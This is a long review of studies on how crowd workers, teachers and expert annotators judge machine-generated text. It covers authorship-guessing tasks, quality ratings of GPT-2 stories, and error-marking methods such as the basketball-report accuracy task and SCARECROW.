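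The category of form was somewhat broader than surface form, since it included repetition and level of detail. Repetition can be a useful clue. In a pilot that Clark and colleagues ran before the main study, with 22 Mechanical Turk workers and 11 graduate students in language technology, the most accurate participants looked for things like repetition and were less likely to mention style. The students mentioned repetition, factual accuracy and common sense more often than the workers did, and the workers mentioned grammar and spelling far more often. So the 47% includes some comments from people who were reading quite well.

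Spelling and grammar errors, formality and clarity each led some workers to answer "machine" and others to answer "human". One worker thought that AI usually has "terrible grammer". Another answered "human" because an Oxford comma was missing, writing "A computer would know better." A third wrote "No bot could write this" and answered "human" because the grammar and punctuation were correct.

This may partly explain why agreement was near zero. If one worker believes that machines make mistakes and another believes that people do, they will disagree about a text with a spelling error even though both are looking at the spelling. Low agreement in the guessing task therefore doesn't show that workers were looking at different things. Workers rating quality would not split this way, because nearly everyone marks bad spelling down.

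The comments about machines were often wrong for a different reason: workers had an outdated idea of what language models could write. Some believed that a machine could not write about love, make up a quotation or produce a recipe. Another read a GPT-3 story about a pirate who would rather be at home with his wife and son, and judged it human because a machine "wouldn't understand" such a wish. That worker had noticed what the story was about, so closer reading would not have corrected the mistake.

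### Three short trainings

Clark and colleagues next tried to improve workers' accuracy with training short enough for an ordinary crowd task. They recruited 1,170 new workers, each of whom saw one of three introductions before judging the same human and GPT-3 texts.

The first was a set of written instructions that advised workers to look for repetition and for inaccurate or contradictory statements, and warned them that grammar, spelling and style could mislead. Reading them took little time, so the pay stayed at $1.25.

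In the second version, workers practised on three texts. After each guess, they saw the right answer and a short explanation of the clues. This version paid $1.75.

The third used the same three texts, but paired each with a text from the other source that began the same way. Workers guessed which text in each pair was written by the machine, then saw the answer and an explanation. They earned $2.25 because they had to read six texts before starting.

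| Training | Stories | News | Recipes | All texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 51% | 50% | 50% |
| Instructions | 50% | 56% | 50% | 52% |
| Examples | 57% | 53% | 56% | 55% |
| Paired comparison | 56% | 52% | 51% | 53% |

Only the examples produced a statistically significant improvement over no training, and only when the researchers combined the results for stories, news and recipes.

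The examples may still have helped with some types of text, because a study with only 130 workers per group could easily miss a modest gain. By a rough calculation, training would have to raise accuracy on one type of text by at least ten points to have an 80% chance of passing the strict significance threshold that Clark and colleagues used to allow for many tests. The largest gain was 8.6 points, for stories. Clark and colleagues suggest that the examples may have corrected a belief that machines can't write creatively.

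The examples also made workers more suspicious. They now answered "human" for about half of GPT-3's texts, down from 64%, and for about 61% of the human ones, down from 65% (again calculated from the published figures). Their confidence grew more than their accuracy. The share of "definitely" answers rose from about 50% to 65%, an increase roughly three times the percentage-point gain in accuracy.

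Clark and colleagues then labelled 150 explanations from workers who had practised on the examples:

| What the labels concerned | No training | After examples |
|---|---|---|
| Form | 47.1% | 32.5% |
| Content | 24.6% | 50.0% |
| Beliefs about machines | 28.3% | 17.5% |

The share of reasons that cited content doubled, while accuracy rose by five points. The experiment can't distinguish between two possible explanations. Workers may have paid more attention to content but found few clues in GPT-3's short texts. Or they may have learned to cite content from the three sample explanations they had just read, one of which described a story as repetitive and going nowhere.

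The researchers also tried training workers by having them rewrite machine text to make it more human-like. Fewer than 30% of the workers stayed with the task, and the researchers had to reject more than half of the work, so they dropped the method.

### Do the stated reasons explain the judgments?

A worker may decide based on a vague impression and mention a missing comma only because the form asks for a reason. Clark and colleagues had only these explanations as evidence, and did not test whether workers actually answered "human" or "machine" more often for texts with more grammar errors.

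In the three main experiments of *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman, 2022), 4,000 people tried to tell whether a person or a language model had written short self-descriptions of the kind found on Airbnb, a dating site and a site for freelance workers. People had written half of them, and GPT-2 or GPT-3 had written the rest. Participants were right 50% to 52% of the time. Neither a bonus for accuracy nor immediate feedback after every answer helped.

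The researchers then measured features of the texts and compared them with the readers' answers. Software counted features such as long words and family terms. A separate group of 1,300 crowd workers marked texts that seemed nonsensical, repetitive or ungrammatical.

| Feature | Effect on the odds that readers suspected AI | Effect on the odds that AI wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsensical content | +11% | +23% |
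| Repetition | +8% | +47% |
| Grammar problems | +5% | −15% |
| Long words | +3% | −22% |
| First-person pronouns | −8% | no clear effect |
| Family words | −9% | no clear effect |

Grammar therefore influenced the raters' judgments as well as their explanations, and on average it led them toward the wrong answer. This supports Clark and colleagues' interpretation of the raters' comments.

The effects are small, though. A statistical model based on these and similar features correctly predicted 57.6% of participants' answers on new texts, while always predicting "human" would have been right about 54% of the time. Most of what made a particular reader suspicious remains unexplained. Some of the misleading cues also involved content, such as a mention of a wife or son, which made a text seem human much as it did with GPT-3's pirate.

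Jakesch and colleagues also asked their participants to explain a judgment, and content was the most common theme, at 40% of responses. Grammar accounted for 28% and tone for 24%. Clark and colleagues' result was quite different, so their 47% for form shouldn't be generalized to all crowd workers. Self-descriptions may draw more attention to content because they consist of facts about a person. The wording of the question may matter too, since Jakesch and colleagues asked people to explain a choice instead of suggesting a change.

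A narrower question seems to help readers notice faults. Jakesch and colleagues would have been right 58.8% of the time if they had called a text machine-written whenever at least a third of the workers checking it marked it as nonsensical or repetitive. People who guessed the author directly were right 51.7% of the time. Part of this difference may arise because the higher figure combines two or three workers' marks on each text, while the lower one is for individuals. Still, the difference suggests that some readers who could spot nonsense when asked about it did not make good use of it when guessing the author.

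### Short texts with no list of errors

Clark and colleagues conclude that evaluators "focused on surface-level text qualities" and that the field needs ratings based on more careful reading. This is plausible, but their experiment gives only indirect evidence about content errors.

One reason is that the texts were short. A passage of just over 100 words has little room for a character to change names or for a news report to contradict its opening. Ippolito and colleagues found that accuracy rose as raters saw more of an excerpt, so longer texts might have helped Clark and colleagues' workers. Length is probably not the whole problem, since OpenAI's participants were no better with 500 words of GPT-3 news than with 200. The longer articles appeared in three stages, 30 seconds apart, and came with comprehension questions, both of which helped participants read closely.

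The lack of an error list is a bigger problem, especially for news stories. GPT-3 continued real local news stories from a headline and one sentence, so it had to make up the rest, including any quotations. A worker couldn't tell that a quotation from a town official was invented without finding the original article.

The human-written stories came from social media comments that nobody had filtered for quality, so readers who correctly noticed that a story was clumsy could easily misjudge whether a person or GPT-3 had written it.

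### Guessing the author is different from judging quality

Researchers have used the guessing task to measure quality, but readers would do no better than chance if a model perfectly imitated mediocre human writing. They could also easily recognise a model's text because it was better than what most people write.

Later studies that measured both detection and preference found that readers can prefer machine text even when they cannot identify it. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) reports that readers in a study of poetry identified the author correctly 46.6% of the time and rated the machine's poems higher than the human poems for rhythm and beauty. Wang, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?*, found that annotators overall preferred human and machine text equally often, but tended to prefer the machine text when they could not clearly identify the source.

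Quality judgments can also depend on surface form when raters don't know who wrote the text. *Detecting the corruption of online questionnaires by artificial intelligence* compared quality ratings for ten pairs of texts, each with one human text and one AI text. Six pairs showed no difference. The AI text scored higher in three pairs, where the human text was informal, with noticeable typos and incomplete sentences. The sample is small, but the result fits the pattern in the summarization studies better than any result from the guessing task does.

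Readers' beliefs about who wrote a text also affect their opinion of it. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), participants chose which of two passages better matched a literary style. Without labels, they chose the AI passage 55.3% of the time. This fell to 47.8% with correct labels and rose to 61.5% when the AI passage was labelled as human. In *Human Bias in the Face of AI* (2024), Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues also found a strong preference for text labelled as human, even after they had swapped the labels. A rater who suspects that a machine wrote a text may therefore rate its quality lower, whether or not the suspicion is right. If researchers ask raters to judge both the authorship and the quality of the same text, one judgment is likely to influence the other.

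### What Clark and colleagues recommended

If researchers must use small crowd tasks, Clark and colleagues advise them to train workers with examples, mainly to show them how good machine text can be and how carefully they need to read. They also advise asking workers for their reasons, because workers may be judging something other than what the researcher intended. A few explanations can be enough to reveal this, although they are weaker evidence of how a worker decided.

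Researchers could also keep a group of qualified workers and train them for longer, or recruit through a service such as Positly. Recruiting this way would probably not be enough for this task, since OpenAI's participants came from Positly and were right only 52% of the time.

They mainly recommend relying less on isolated ratings of a text and more on tasks that give people a reason to care about its content. In one example, TuringAdvice, people judge whether a model's advice would be helpful. In others, people write a story with a model's suggestions, so a suggestion that contradicts the plot hinders the writer.

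They also mention a guessing game, *RoFT* (2020), in which players read a text sentence by sentence and try to find where a machine took over from a human writer. The game requires closer reading than a single guess about a whole passage, but paid players can still be careless. When its developers paid 200 Mechanical Turk workers to play, about 25% failed the attention checks, which told them which answer to choose.

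Finally, Clark and colleagues ask researchers to publish the instructions and training they give raters. Many papers still omit these details. Human evaluation has also become less common in conference papers on generating longer texts, falling from 61% of papers in 2023 to 43% in 2025, according to Mei and colleagues.

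## 2021: crowd workers and English teachers rate the same stories

In the same year, Karpinska and colleagues asked raters for scores instead of guesses. They reviewed 45 papers to learn how researchers usually collect ratings of stories, then used the same set-up to have crowd workers and English teachers score the same stories.

The human-written stories came from a Reddit forum where users write fiction in response to short prompts. In one prompt, the narrator is the tenth of ten legendary toothpaste reviewers and is hunted by the other nine. Karpinska and colleagues picked 200 prompts and took one Reddit user's story for each. They trained a medium-sized GPT-2 model on other stories from the forum and used it to generate stories from the same 200 prompts. They cut every story at the end of a sentence so that none ran past 150 words.

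Raters scored each story from 1 to 5 on grammar, coherence (how well the sentences fit together), relevance to the prompt, and likability. Three people rated each story. The crowd workers came from Mechanical Turk, lived in English-speaking countries, and had at least 1,000 approved tasks and an approval rate above 90%. The three teachers came from the researchers' personal networks and had a degree or certificate in teaching English to speakers of other languages.

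Fiction has few facts to check, but coherence and relevance still depend on what a story says. Raters could see the prompt and the whole text.

Some workers saw only human stories, some saw only GPT-2 stories, and a third group saw both stories for a prompt on one screen and scored each. The human-only version ran on three days. Every version used new workers. The teachers rated all 200 human stories first and the GPT-2 stories a week later. Nobody told the raters that a machine had written any of the texts.

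| Raters | Coherence: human | Coherence: GPT-2 | Relevance: human | Relevance: GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd, different workers for each kind of story | 3.92–4.11 | 3.82 | 3.46–3.71 | 3.44 |
| Crowd, both stories side by side | 3.83 | 3.39 | 3.49 | 2.70 |
| Teachers | 4.38 | 3.73 | 3.82 | 2.54 |

Workers who saw only GPT-2's stories scored them almost as high as other workers scored the human ones. Workers who saw both kinds scored GPT-2's clearly lower, and the teachers gave the two kinds the most different scores.

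Both groups rated the grammar of the human and GPT-2 stories about the same, so someone who judged only the English would have had no reason to prefer either. The workers who saw the stories in pairs gave the human ones 3.83 and GPT-2's 3.82, and the teachers gave the human ones 4.50 and GPT-2's 4.56.

The teachers rated the coherence of GPT-2's stories only slightly lower than the crowd did (3.73 against 3.82). They separated human stories from GPT-2's on coherence mostly by scoring the human ones higher than the crowd did. The article's discussion makes the teachers look harsher because it compares their 3.73 with 4.11, a crowd score for human stories. The teachers did rate GPT-2's stories much lower than the crowd on relevance (2.54 against 3.44).

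Workers who saw only GPT-2's stories scored coherence 0.12 points below grammar, while the teachers' gap was 0.83 points. These workers may have judged coherence by how well the sentences read. But they also had no better stories to compare these with, which could also explain the small gap.

### Scores that moved from day to day

Karpinska and colleagues conclude that workers who see only human or only GPT-2 stories fail to distinguish GPT-2's writing from people's, but their significance tests are less clear-cut. GPT-2 scored significantly lower on coherence and relevance when compared with the first day's ratings of human stories. It scored significantly lower on relevance and likability when compared with the second day's ratings, and only on coherence when compared with the third day's.

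These tests treat all 600 ratings of each kind of story as independent, which Steen and Markert had shown to be risky. Most workers rated one or two stories, but a very few rated more than half of them, so one busy worker's habits could shift an average. The three teachers' ratings have the same problem, though the differences in their scores were much larger.

The human stories, entry requirements and time of day were the same on all three days, but average relevance fell from 3.71 on the first two days to 3.46 on the third. Likability rose from 3.37 to 3.73, then fell to 3.42. A researcher who had used only the third day's ratings would have found GPT-2 as good as people at following a prompt. On the second day, alpha was close to zero for all four qualities. The GPT-2-only version ran once, so nobody knows how much its scores would have varied from day to day.

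Location mattered more. Workers with equally good records but outside the main English-speaking countries gave the human stories 3.45 for coherence and 3.25 for relevance, both lower than the scores that workers in those countries gave GPT-2's stories. A study that had the first group rate the human stories and the second rate GPT-2's could have reported that GPT-2 writes better stories than people do.

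### Thirteen seconds a story

Mechanical Turk recorded an average of 360 seconds per story for one worker. But workers often accept several tasks at once and do them one after another, so the recorded times include waiting. Karpinska and colleagues instead measured the time between submissions, which gave the worker a mean of 22 seconds and a median of 13. Finishing one of these stories in 13 seconds means reading around 500 words a minute or more, with no time left for the prompt or the four questions. The fastest teacher took about four times as long.

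The corrected times can also be wrong. A worker who read several stories in separate tabs and then submitted them all together would appear to have rushed every story but the first.

The researchers tried discarding all ratings from workers whose median time was under 40 seconds. This removed 42% of the ratings on average, and between 20% and 72% in individual experiments. Stricter entry requirements made little difference. When workers needed 10,000 approved tasks and a 99% approval rate, the filter still removed 35% of the ratings.

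On the second day, the filter raised the human stories' coherence score from 3.92 to 4.33, close to the teachers' 4.38. So the crowd and the teachers may have differed partly because some workers didn't take enough time. Relevance hardly changed, however, and the researchers give filtered scores only for human stories, so we don't know whether the slower workers would also have marked GPT-2's stories down.

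The teachers spent an average of 87 seconds on each GPT-2 story, compared with 70 on each human-written one. They said coherence was the hardest quality to rate in the GPT-2 stories because they kept trying to work out what the author had meant.

### Expertise or calibration

Karpinska and colleagues recommend expert raters whenever possible, but their results don't show that expertise made the difference, because the teachers had also seen far more stories to compare each one with. The teachers had already scored 200 human stories when they reached GPT-2's, while the workers who rated only GPT-2's stories had seen no human ones in the task. The teachers also said they needed 10 to 20 stories to get used to the rating scale, and most workers rated far fewer than that.

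Comparing scores from different groups of people can be very misleading. In *Illusory inconsistencies in judgment*, Leong, McKenzie and colleagues (2019) discuss a 1999 experiment in which one group rated how large the number 9 is and another group rated 221. The 9 got the higher average rating, though anyone who saw both numbers would presumably have rated 221 higher. Leong and colleagues attribute the result to the 1–10 scale and the instructions.

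Raters with too little practice also score items too similarly. In an experiment from *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation* (2022), 240 crowd workers rated the same five items, with two workers for each of the 120 possible orders. The items' average scores were close together at the start of a sequence and spread apart by the end, as workers learned how good and bad the items could be. Even the first scores partly reflected quality, though. If the same holds for stories, workers who rate only one or two should detect a real difference but understate it. The crowd's separate ratings of human and GPT-2 stories fit this pattern.

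When workers saw a human-written story and a GPT-2 story together, the gap between their ratings of the two moved about halfway toward the teachers' gap. Over the three days, workers who saw only one kind of story rated the human-written stories an average of 0.21 points above GPT-2's on coherence and 0.19 on relevance. The gaps were 0.44 and 0.79 for workers who saw pairs, and 0.65 and 1.28 for teachers. Expertise could explain the remaining difference, but so could practice or care. The teachers each read 400 stories and knew the researchers, and some of the workers who saw pairs rushed.

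### Repeating the teachers' ratings

To check the result, Karpinska and colleagues hired three more certified teachers through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers. These teachers scored the human stories 4.55 for coherence and GPT-2's 3.99, which was higher than the crowd's coherence score for GPT-2. For relevance, they gave GPT-2's stories 3.02 and the human stories either 4.25 or 4.02, depending on which table in the article is correct. So the result doesn't depend on three particular teachers. But the new teachers also rated the human stories first, so their lower scores for GPT-2 could still come from either expertise or calibration.

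Chiang and Lee (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluation?*, changed the order in which teachers rated the stories. They trained their own GPT-2 on the same forum and hired three Upwork teachers, who rated 200 GPT-2 stories and immediately afterward 200 human ones. Three other teachers rated all 400 in random order. Both groups still preferred the human stories on coherence, relevance and likability. With the random order, grammar scores were again nearly equal, at 3.89 and 3.88.

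The order of the stories therefore doesn't explain the teachers' preference. The best evidence that teachers bring their own standard comes from those who rated GPT-2 first. Like the crowd workers who rated only GPT-2, they had no human stories from the task to compare with, but they scored GPT-2 lower, at 3.19 for coherence and 2.38 for relevance, compared with the crowd's 3.82 and 3.44. They may have been using their experience of marking students' work. This evidence is only suggestive because the scores come from two studies that used different GPT-2 stories.

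Chiang and Lee did not test crowd workers, because they thought the earlier results were reason enough not to use such workers. A direct test would give teachers and crowd workers the same random mixture of stories and the same amount of practice.

*Of Human Criteria and Automatic Metrics* (Chhun, Colombo and colleagues, 2022) reports a crowd study of stories from the same forum. Chhun and colleagues followed the advice of Karpinska and colleagues and showed workers the human story next to the one they were rating. They also rejected answers given in under 30 seconds and asked for the first character's name to check that workers had read the story. The workers gave human stories 4.43 for coherence and GPT-2's 3.29, a wider gap than any group of teachers found.

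| Who rated | How they saw the stories | Coherence gap | Relevance gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd, Karpinska and colleagues | One kind only | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Crowd, Karpinska and colleagues | Side by side | 0.44 | 0.79 |
| Teachers, Karpinska and colleagues | Human first | 0.65 | 1.28 |
| Upwork teachers, Karpinska and colleagues | Human first | 0.56 | 1.00 or 1.23 |
| Upwork teachers, Chiang and Lee | GPT-2 first | 1.10 | 0.97 |
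| Upwork teachers, Chiang and Lee | Random order | 0.86 | 1.34 |
| Crowd, Chhun and colleagues | Human story alongside | 1.14 | 1.36 |

The last row shows that crowd workers can mark GPT-2 down as heavily as teachers do. These workers were unusually practised, since three of them gave more than 78% of the ratings, each rating about 800 stories. Showing them the human story for comparison may also have suggested which text they should rate higher.

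The teachers often disagreed with each other. In the first study, their alpha for the coherence of human stories was 0.14, the same as the crowd's on its first day. They agreed much more on the relevance of GPT-2's stories (0.54), and they found relevance the easiest quality to judge. Two of them later discussed 60 of the ratings they had disagreed on most and settled about 80% of them. Some of the disagreements were lapses of attention.

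One of the GPT-2 stories in Chiang and Lee's study begins "It had been months since they found me dead" and follows a lonely narrator who keeps walking. The prompt was about each death being the end of a whole world. ChatGPT gave the story top scores for coherence and relevance, and the researchers asked three teachers whether they agreed with those scores. The teachers believed another teacher had given them. One teacher agreed with both scores, and another would have taken a point off for coherence. The third found the story disjointed and saw no link to the prompt.

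### Newer models and trained readers

All these comparisons assume that the human stories deserve higher scores, which was reasonable with GPT-2 but soon became doubtful. In a 2022 test reported in *The Next Chapter* (Xie, Cohn and Lau, 2023), crowd workers scored GPT-3's stories 4.67 for coherence and human stories from the same Reddit forum 4.22. The workers didn't score all generated stories generously, since they gave the older systems between 2.63 and 3.08, and judges from the researchers' own institution produced consistent results. However, the researchers had cut the human stories off after ten sentences, which put them at a disadvantage.

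With stronger models, experts and non-experts sometimes reach opposite verdicts. *Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models* (Ismayilzada, Stevenson and van der Plas, 2024) collected five-sentence stories from 60 people and 60 models. Two psychology graduate students with creative writing experience gave the human stories 3.58 out of 5 for creativity and the models' stories 2.33. Raters from Prolific gave the human stories 2.45 and the models' 3.65. This reversal is harder to blame on calibration, because too little practice would normally only shrink the difference.

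Still, practice could have contributed to the difference. Prolific raters' scores rose with the number of different words in a story, while the experts' rose with how much a story differed from others on the same theme. Only someone who has read the others can notice that, and the experts read all 431 stories, while each Prolific rater read about 14. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) also describes a group of mostly lay readers whose judgments depend on features such as readability and varied vocabulary.

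Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, made a fairer comparison because both groups of readers chose the better of two passages, so there was no rating scale to calibrate. Each pair had one passage by a person and one by a 2024 model, both imitating a well-known author. The 28 readers from graduate creative writing programmes chose the model's passage as better written about 27% of the time, while 516 college-educated readers from Prolific chose it about 57% of the time (calculated from the published odds ratios). The readers' training does seem to matter, though the 28 had also written the human passages and may have favoured their own kind of writing, even though they never judged their own work. When the researchers trained a model on each author's books, both groups preferred its passages, the graduate programme readers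 58% of the time and the Prolific readers 70%.

These are differences in literary taste. They are weaker evidence about whether training helps a reader notice that a story contradicts itself.

### What the ratings cost

Karpinska and colleagues paid $144 on Mechanical Turk for three ratings of each of 200 stories. The same number of ratings cost $187.50 from teachers they knew and $262.50 from teachers on Upwork. Chiang and Lee paid their teachers $420 for the same amount of work. If a 40-second filter removes 42% of the Mechanical Turk ratings, each remaining one costs 41 cents, compared with 31 cents for a rating from the teachers Karpinska and colleagues knew and 44 cents for one from the Upwork teachers.

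Rating stories side by side cost less than rating the two kinds separately and gave better results. Workers earned 35 cents for a pair of stories and 20 cents for a single one.

For researchers who still need crowd workers, Karpinska and colleagues suggest practice stories, filtering by actual working time, and a limit on how many stories each worker may rate. A limit would stop a few fast workers from dominating the averages, but if it were much below 20 stories, many workers would reach it before they got used to the rating scale.

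## 2020–2022: marking each error instead of rating the whole text

When a teacher gives a story 3 out of 5 for coherence, nobody else can tell which sentences lowered the score. Around 2020, some researchers in both text generation and machine translation began asking raters to mark individual errors instead. Another person can then check whether the marked words are really errors.

### Twenty errors in a basketball report

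Thomson and Reiter (2020), in *A Gold Standard Methodology for Evaluating Accuracy in Data-To-Text Systems*, tried marking individual errors in 21 basketball reports, averaging 289 words, that three neural systems had written from tables of game statistics. Three Mechanical Turk workers read every report, looked up what had happened in the game, highlighted each false statement, named the type of error and wrote a correction. Thomson and Reiter then merged the three sets of annotations and kept the errors that at least two workers had found.

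A statement counted as an error only if it was false in the real world. The systems had no data about a team's next game but often named an opponent anyway. If the named opponent was right, it was not an error, although Maynez and colleagues' annotators would have marked it as unsupported.

The examples in the table come from a sample report that Thomson and Reiter put together to illustrate the types. The counts are for the 21 real reports.

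| Type | Example | Errors | All three workers agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | A half-time score of 59–42, when it was 46–52 | 184 | 124 |
| Name | A game on "Monday" that took place on Wednesday | 105 | 75 |
| Word | A "strong" first half for the team that was behind | 80 | 29 |
| Context | "Isaiah Thomas added 15 points", right after a sentence about the other team's scoring | 19 | 7 |
| Not checkable | A player's scoring average up to that point in the season | 6 | 1 |
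| Other | Any other fault | 3 | 1 |

For another 21 errors, no type had a majority, which brings the total to 418, or about 20 per report. The context error contains no false statement, since Thomas did score 15 points, but readers will assume he played for the wrong team. Workers agreed less about context errors than about names and numbers, which they could look up. In most disagreements, one worker had not marked the error, and Thomson and Reiter judged that the worker had usually overlooked it.

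The number of errors depends partly on how workers mark them. If a report credits Lou Williams with another player's 30 points and six rebounds, workers could mark either one wrong name or two wrong numbers. They were instructed to choose the option with fewer errors.

Thomson and Reiter estimate that a published sports story should have less than one error. The usual automatic check had given systems of this kind scores above 90%, but it found only 34% of the number errors and 39% of the name errors in these reports. Human ratings were the other common option, but Reiter (2023) argues in the blog post *Evaluating factual accuracy in complex data-to-text* that asking crowd workers to rate or rank texts for accuracy does not work well and does not show the type or severity of the errors.

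Suitable workers were hard to find, even among applicants with a US bachelor's degree and Amazon's "Masters" status for reliable workers. Eighteen people took a qualifying test in which they had to find 70% of the known errors in a report. Ten made no effort, four tried and failed, and one passed but did no further work. The three who passed and continued were men aged 30 to 60 who regularly played or watched basketball. They earned $8 per report, or about $20 an hour, and with fees and screening each report cost about $30.

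### How many errors the basketball workers missed

The same three workers eventually marked 90 reports in three rounds. Thomson and Reiter (2022) report in *The Accuracy Evaluation Shared Task as a Retrospective Reproduction Study* that the rounds averaged 19.6, 20.6 and 20.7 errors per report, respectively. The workers were therefore consistent, though other people might not have found the same errors.

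In a journal article with the same title as the blog post, Thomson, Reiter and Sundararajan (2023) checked how accurate the workers' marks were. Four people, including the three original workers, judged every mark the workers had not all agreed on. By this test, each worker's precision was between 92% and 98%, and recall was between 82% and 87%.

The recall figures are probably too high, because the list of real errors contained only those that at least two of the three workers had found. If three people each independently found half of the errors in a text, the list would contain only half of the errors, and each person would have found 75% of those on it.

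Thomson and colleagues got better evidence from a separate test, in which they planted 355 errors in 40 human-written reports, for example by swapping two players' names or changing "win" to "loss". Three workers checked each report, and 94% of the errors were found by at least two of them. If the workers missed errors independently, each found about 85%. The planted errors were simple, so workers probably find a smaller share of context errors.

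The workers also found 63 errors that the human writers had made, such as 43 minutes of playing time instead of 34. That is 1.6 per report, compared with 16 to 23 for the three neural systems. (Both figures leave out statements that nobody could check.)

The system with the fewest errors in numbers made the most context errors, 1.1 per report, while the other two systems made 0.2 and 0.3. The systems had written about different games, so the comparison is rough. But a single accuracy score would not show that this system copied figures more reliably and misled readers more often about who played for whom.

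*Generation Challenges* (Thomson and Reiter, 2021) reports a competition to find the same errors more cheaply. In the best entry, a program highlighted suspicious words and one person then marked the errors, with a recall of 84% and a precision of 88%. The program's highlights alone had a recall of 50%, and only a third of them were real errors, so the person had to discard many false highlights and find many errors the program had missed. None of the fully automatic entries found any context errors.

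### Ten types of error for text without a public record

Most generated text has nothing as convenient to check it against as the public record of a basketball game. Dou and colleagues designed their method, SCARECROW, for machine-written continuations of news articles. They wanted error types that ordinary readers could recognise after an hour or two of training, and refined the list in pilot studies with 30 crowd workers.

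| Group | Type | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Language errors | Grammar and usage | "Emoticons" instead of "emotions" |
| | Off-prompt | An article about dogs turns to visits to the dentist |
| | Redundant | A sentence says twice that people got rid of clutter |
| | Self-contradiction | A plan to replace cardboard packaging becomes a plan to use less plastic |
| | Incoherent | A man draws a map on his wife's cheese toast |
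| Factual errors | Bad math | Half of 500,000 followers is about 4,000 |
| | Encyclopedic | An acid is a chemical element |
| | Commonsense | Nearly 100,000 astronauts live above the South Pole |
| Reader issues | Needs Google | The name and job of an obscure official |
| | Technical jargon | "Photovoltaic" |

Encyclopedic errors are statements the reader already knows to be false. Reader issues may not be errors, because a statement labelled "Needs Google" could be true.

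The error groups do not match the distinction between surface form and content. Self-contradiction counts as a language error here, even though it is a fault in what the text says. An off-prompt passage can also be a fault in content if it contradicts the opening sentence.

In the paid qualifying test, workers could earn up to 50 points for marking one named type of error in each of several short texts, 30 for answering multiple-choice questions about the error types, and 20 for finding errors in a realistic paragraph, where five of the seven known errors were enough for full marks. The test therefore mainly checked whether workers understood the error types.

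Each paragraph in the main study continued the first sentence of a news article from January 2020 and was 80 to 145 tokens long. Workers knew that a person had written the first sentence but not who had written the rest. Ten workers marked each of about 1,300 paragraphs, which gave 13,056 annotations and nearly 42,000 marks. At $3.50 each, the annotations come to about $46,000 before platform fees and training.

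### The Apple car

Dou and colleagues demonstrate the method on a paragraph by GPT-3. The opening sentence, by a human journalist, was "The long-rumored Apple car might finally become a reality." GPT-3 continued with a quotation credited to the *Financial Times* about Apple's talks with manufacturers. It then compared the news to the launch of CarPlay, Apple's software for car dashboards, and listed several things Apple had supposedly done for that launch. The researchers marked seven problems:

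| Marked passage | Type | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Loose ends" | Grammar and usage | The phrase fits neither the rumour nor the launch |
| The CarPlay launch | Off-prompt | CarPlay involves cars but is not relevant to an Apple car |
| Hiring 1,200 engineers | Commonsense | This would be a strange thing to do during a launch |
| Building a CarPlay testing track | Commonsense | A driving track makes no sense for CarPlay |
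| Developing a Lincoln Navigator | Commonsense | Apple would develop its own car, and this one already exists |
| Hiring Burberry's head of product design to combine software and hardware | Commonsense | This person would lack the technical expertise |
| A closing remark about a 2015 conference and "another Monday" | Off-prompt | The subject changes abruptly |

A worker might grade the Lincoln Navigator error as a 2 for severity, which means the text is understandable but has a clear problem. One worker in the main study explained a mark on another text by writing, "It's hard to believe 50,000 people were homeschooled by one person."

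Until its last line, the paragraph reads like ordinary technology news, and a rater who judged only the English would find little to object to. Most of the marks depend on knowing what CarPlay, a Lincoln Navigator or Burberry is. Some are also debatable, since another reader could reasonably believe that Apple would hire a designer from a fashion company. None of the seven marks concerns the *Financial Times* quotation, which a reader would have to look up to verify.

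### Which errors became rarer in larger models

The study compared human text with text from four models, all now outdated. GPT-2 Small had 117 million parameters, GPT-2 XL and Grover had 1.5 billion, and GPT-3 had 175 billion. Grover had the same design as GPT-2 XL but was trained on news. For each type of error, Dou and colleagues measured the average share of a paragraph's words that workers had marked with that error.

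Encyclopedic errors, commonsense errors and incoherence became rarer as models grew or were trained on news, and were rarest in human text. Off-prompt passages, math errors and grammar errors stopped declining before GPT-3. Human writers made fewer grammar errors than GPT-3 and went off-prompt less often, but made about as many math errors.

GPT-2 Small produced fewer self-contradictions than most of the larger models. The researchers suspect that its text was too incoherent to make a clear statement and then reverse it. A low count for one type of error can therefore be a sign of worse text.

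GPT-3 repeated itself about as often as the smaller models, but its repetitions were longer. It tended to rephrase one idea over several sentences, while GPT-2 repeated words and short phrases.

Not all of these trends are firm. GPT-3 also had different training data from GPT-2, so size alone may not explain its improvement. Grammar errors did become rarer in GPT-3 when the researchers counted marks instead of marked words. Weighting the marks by severity did not change the order of the models.

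### The effect of how the model chooses words

In these comparisons, every model drew each word at random from the likeliest candidates, which together held 96% of the probability. Dou and colleagues then tried other settings for GPT-3. One of them, temperature, controls how strongly the model favours likely words. At a temperature of zero it always takes the likeliest word. Another setting, the frequency penalty, makes a word less likely each time the model uses it:

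new score = old score − α × (number of earlier uses)

The researchers set α to 0 or 1. The scores are logarithmic, so setting both α and the temperature to 1 divides the odds of a word that has already appeared three times by e³, or about 20.

More randomness led to more off-prompt text and less repetition. The penalty reduced errors at every setting tested, and most when GPT-3 always took the likeliest word. That setting produced GPT-3's worst text without the penalty, and workers marked more of it as faulty than they did of GPT-2 XL's text. Adding the penalty made it GPT-3's best setting, with about as few error marks as human writing.

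A comparison of two models is therefore also a comparison of their settings. The measure matters as well, as a simple count of marks shows (calculated from the published totals, with reader issues included):

| Text | Marks per annotation |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 4.6 |
| GPT-2 XL | 3.8 |
| Grover | 3.8 |
| GPT-3, standard setting | 3.0 |
| GPT-3, likeliest word, no penalty | 3.3 |
| GPT-3, likeliest word, penalty | 2.7 |
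| Human | 2.9 |

By this count, GPT-3 without the penalty looks better than GPT-2 XL, probably because one mark can cover several repetitive sentences. The human articles look about as faulty as GPT-3's standard text, but they have the most "Needs Google" and jargon marks, since real news contains many specific claims.

### As many marks as human text, but more real errors

Dou and colleagues doubted that GPT-3's best text was as free of errors as human news, so one of them reread 160 of the marks, ten for each of the eight types of error in each kind of text. The researchers set aside marks on human articles for stray links and advertisements that software had copied from the web along with the text. Allowing for how common each type was, they estimated that 48% of the remaining marks on GPT-3's text were real errors, compared with 9% of those on human text.

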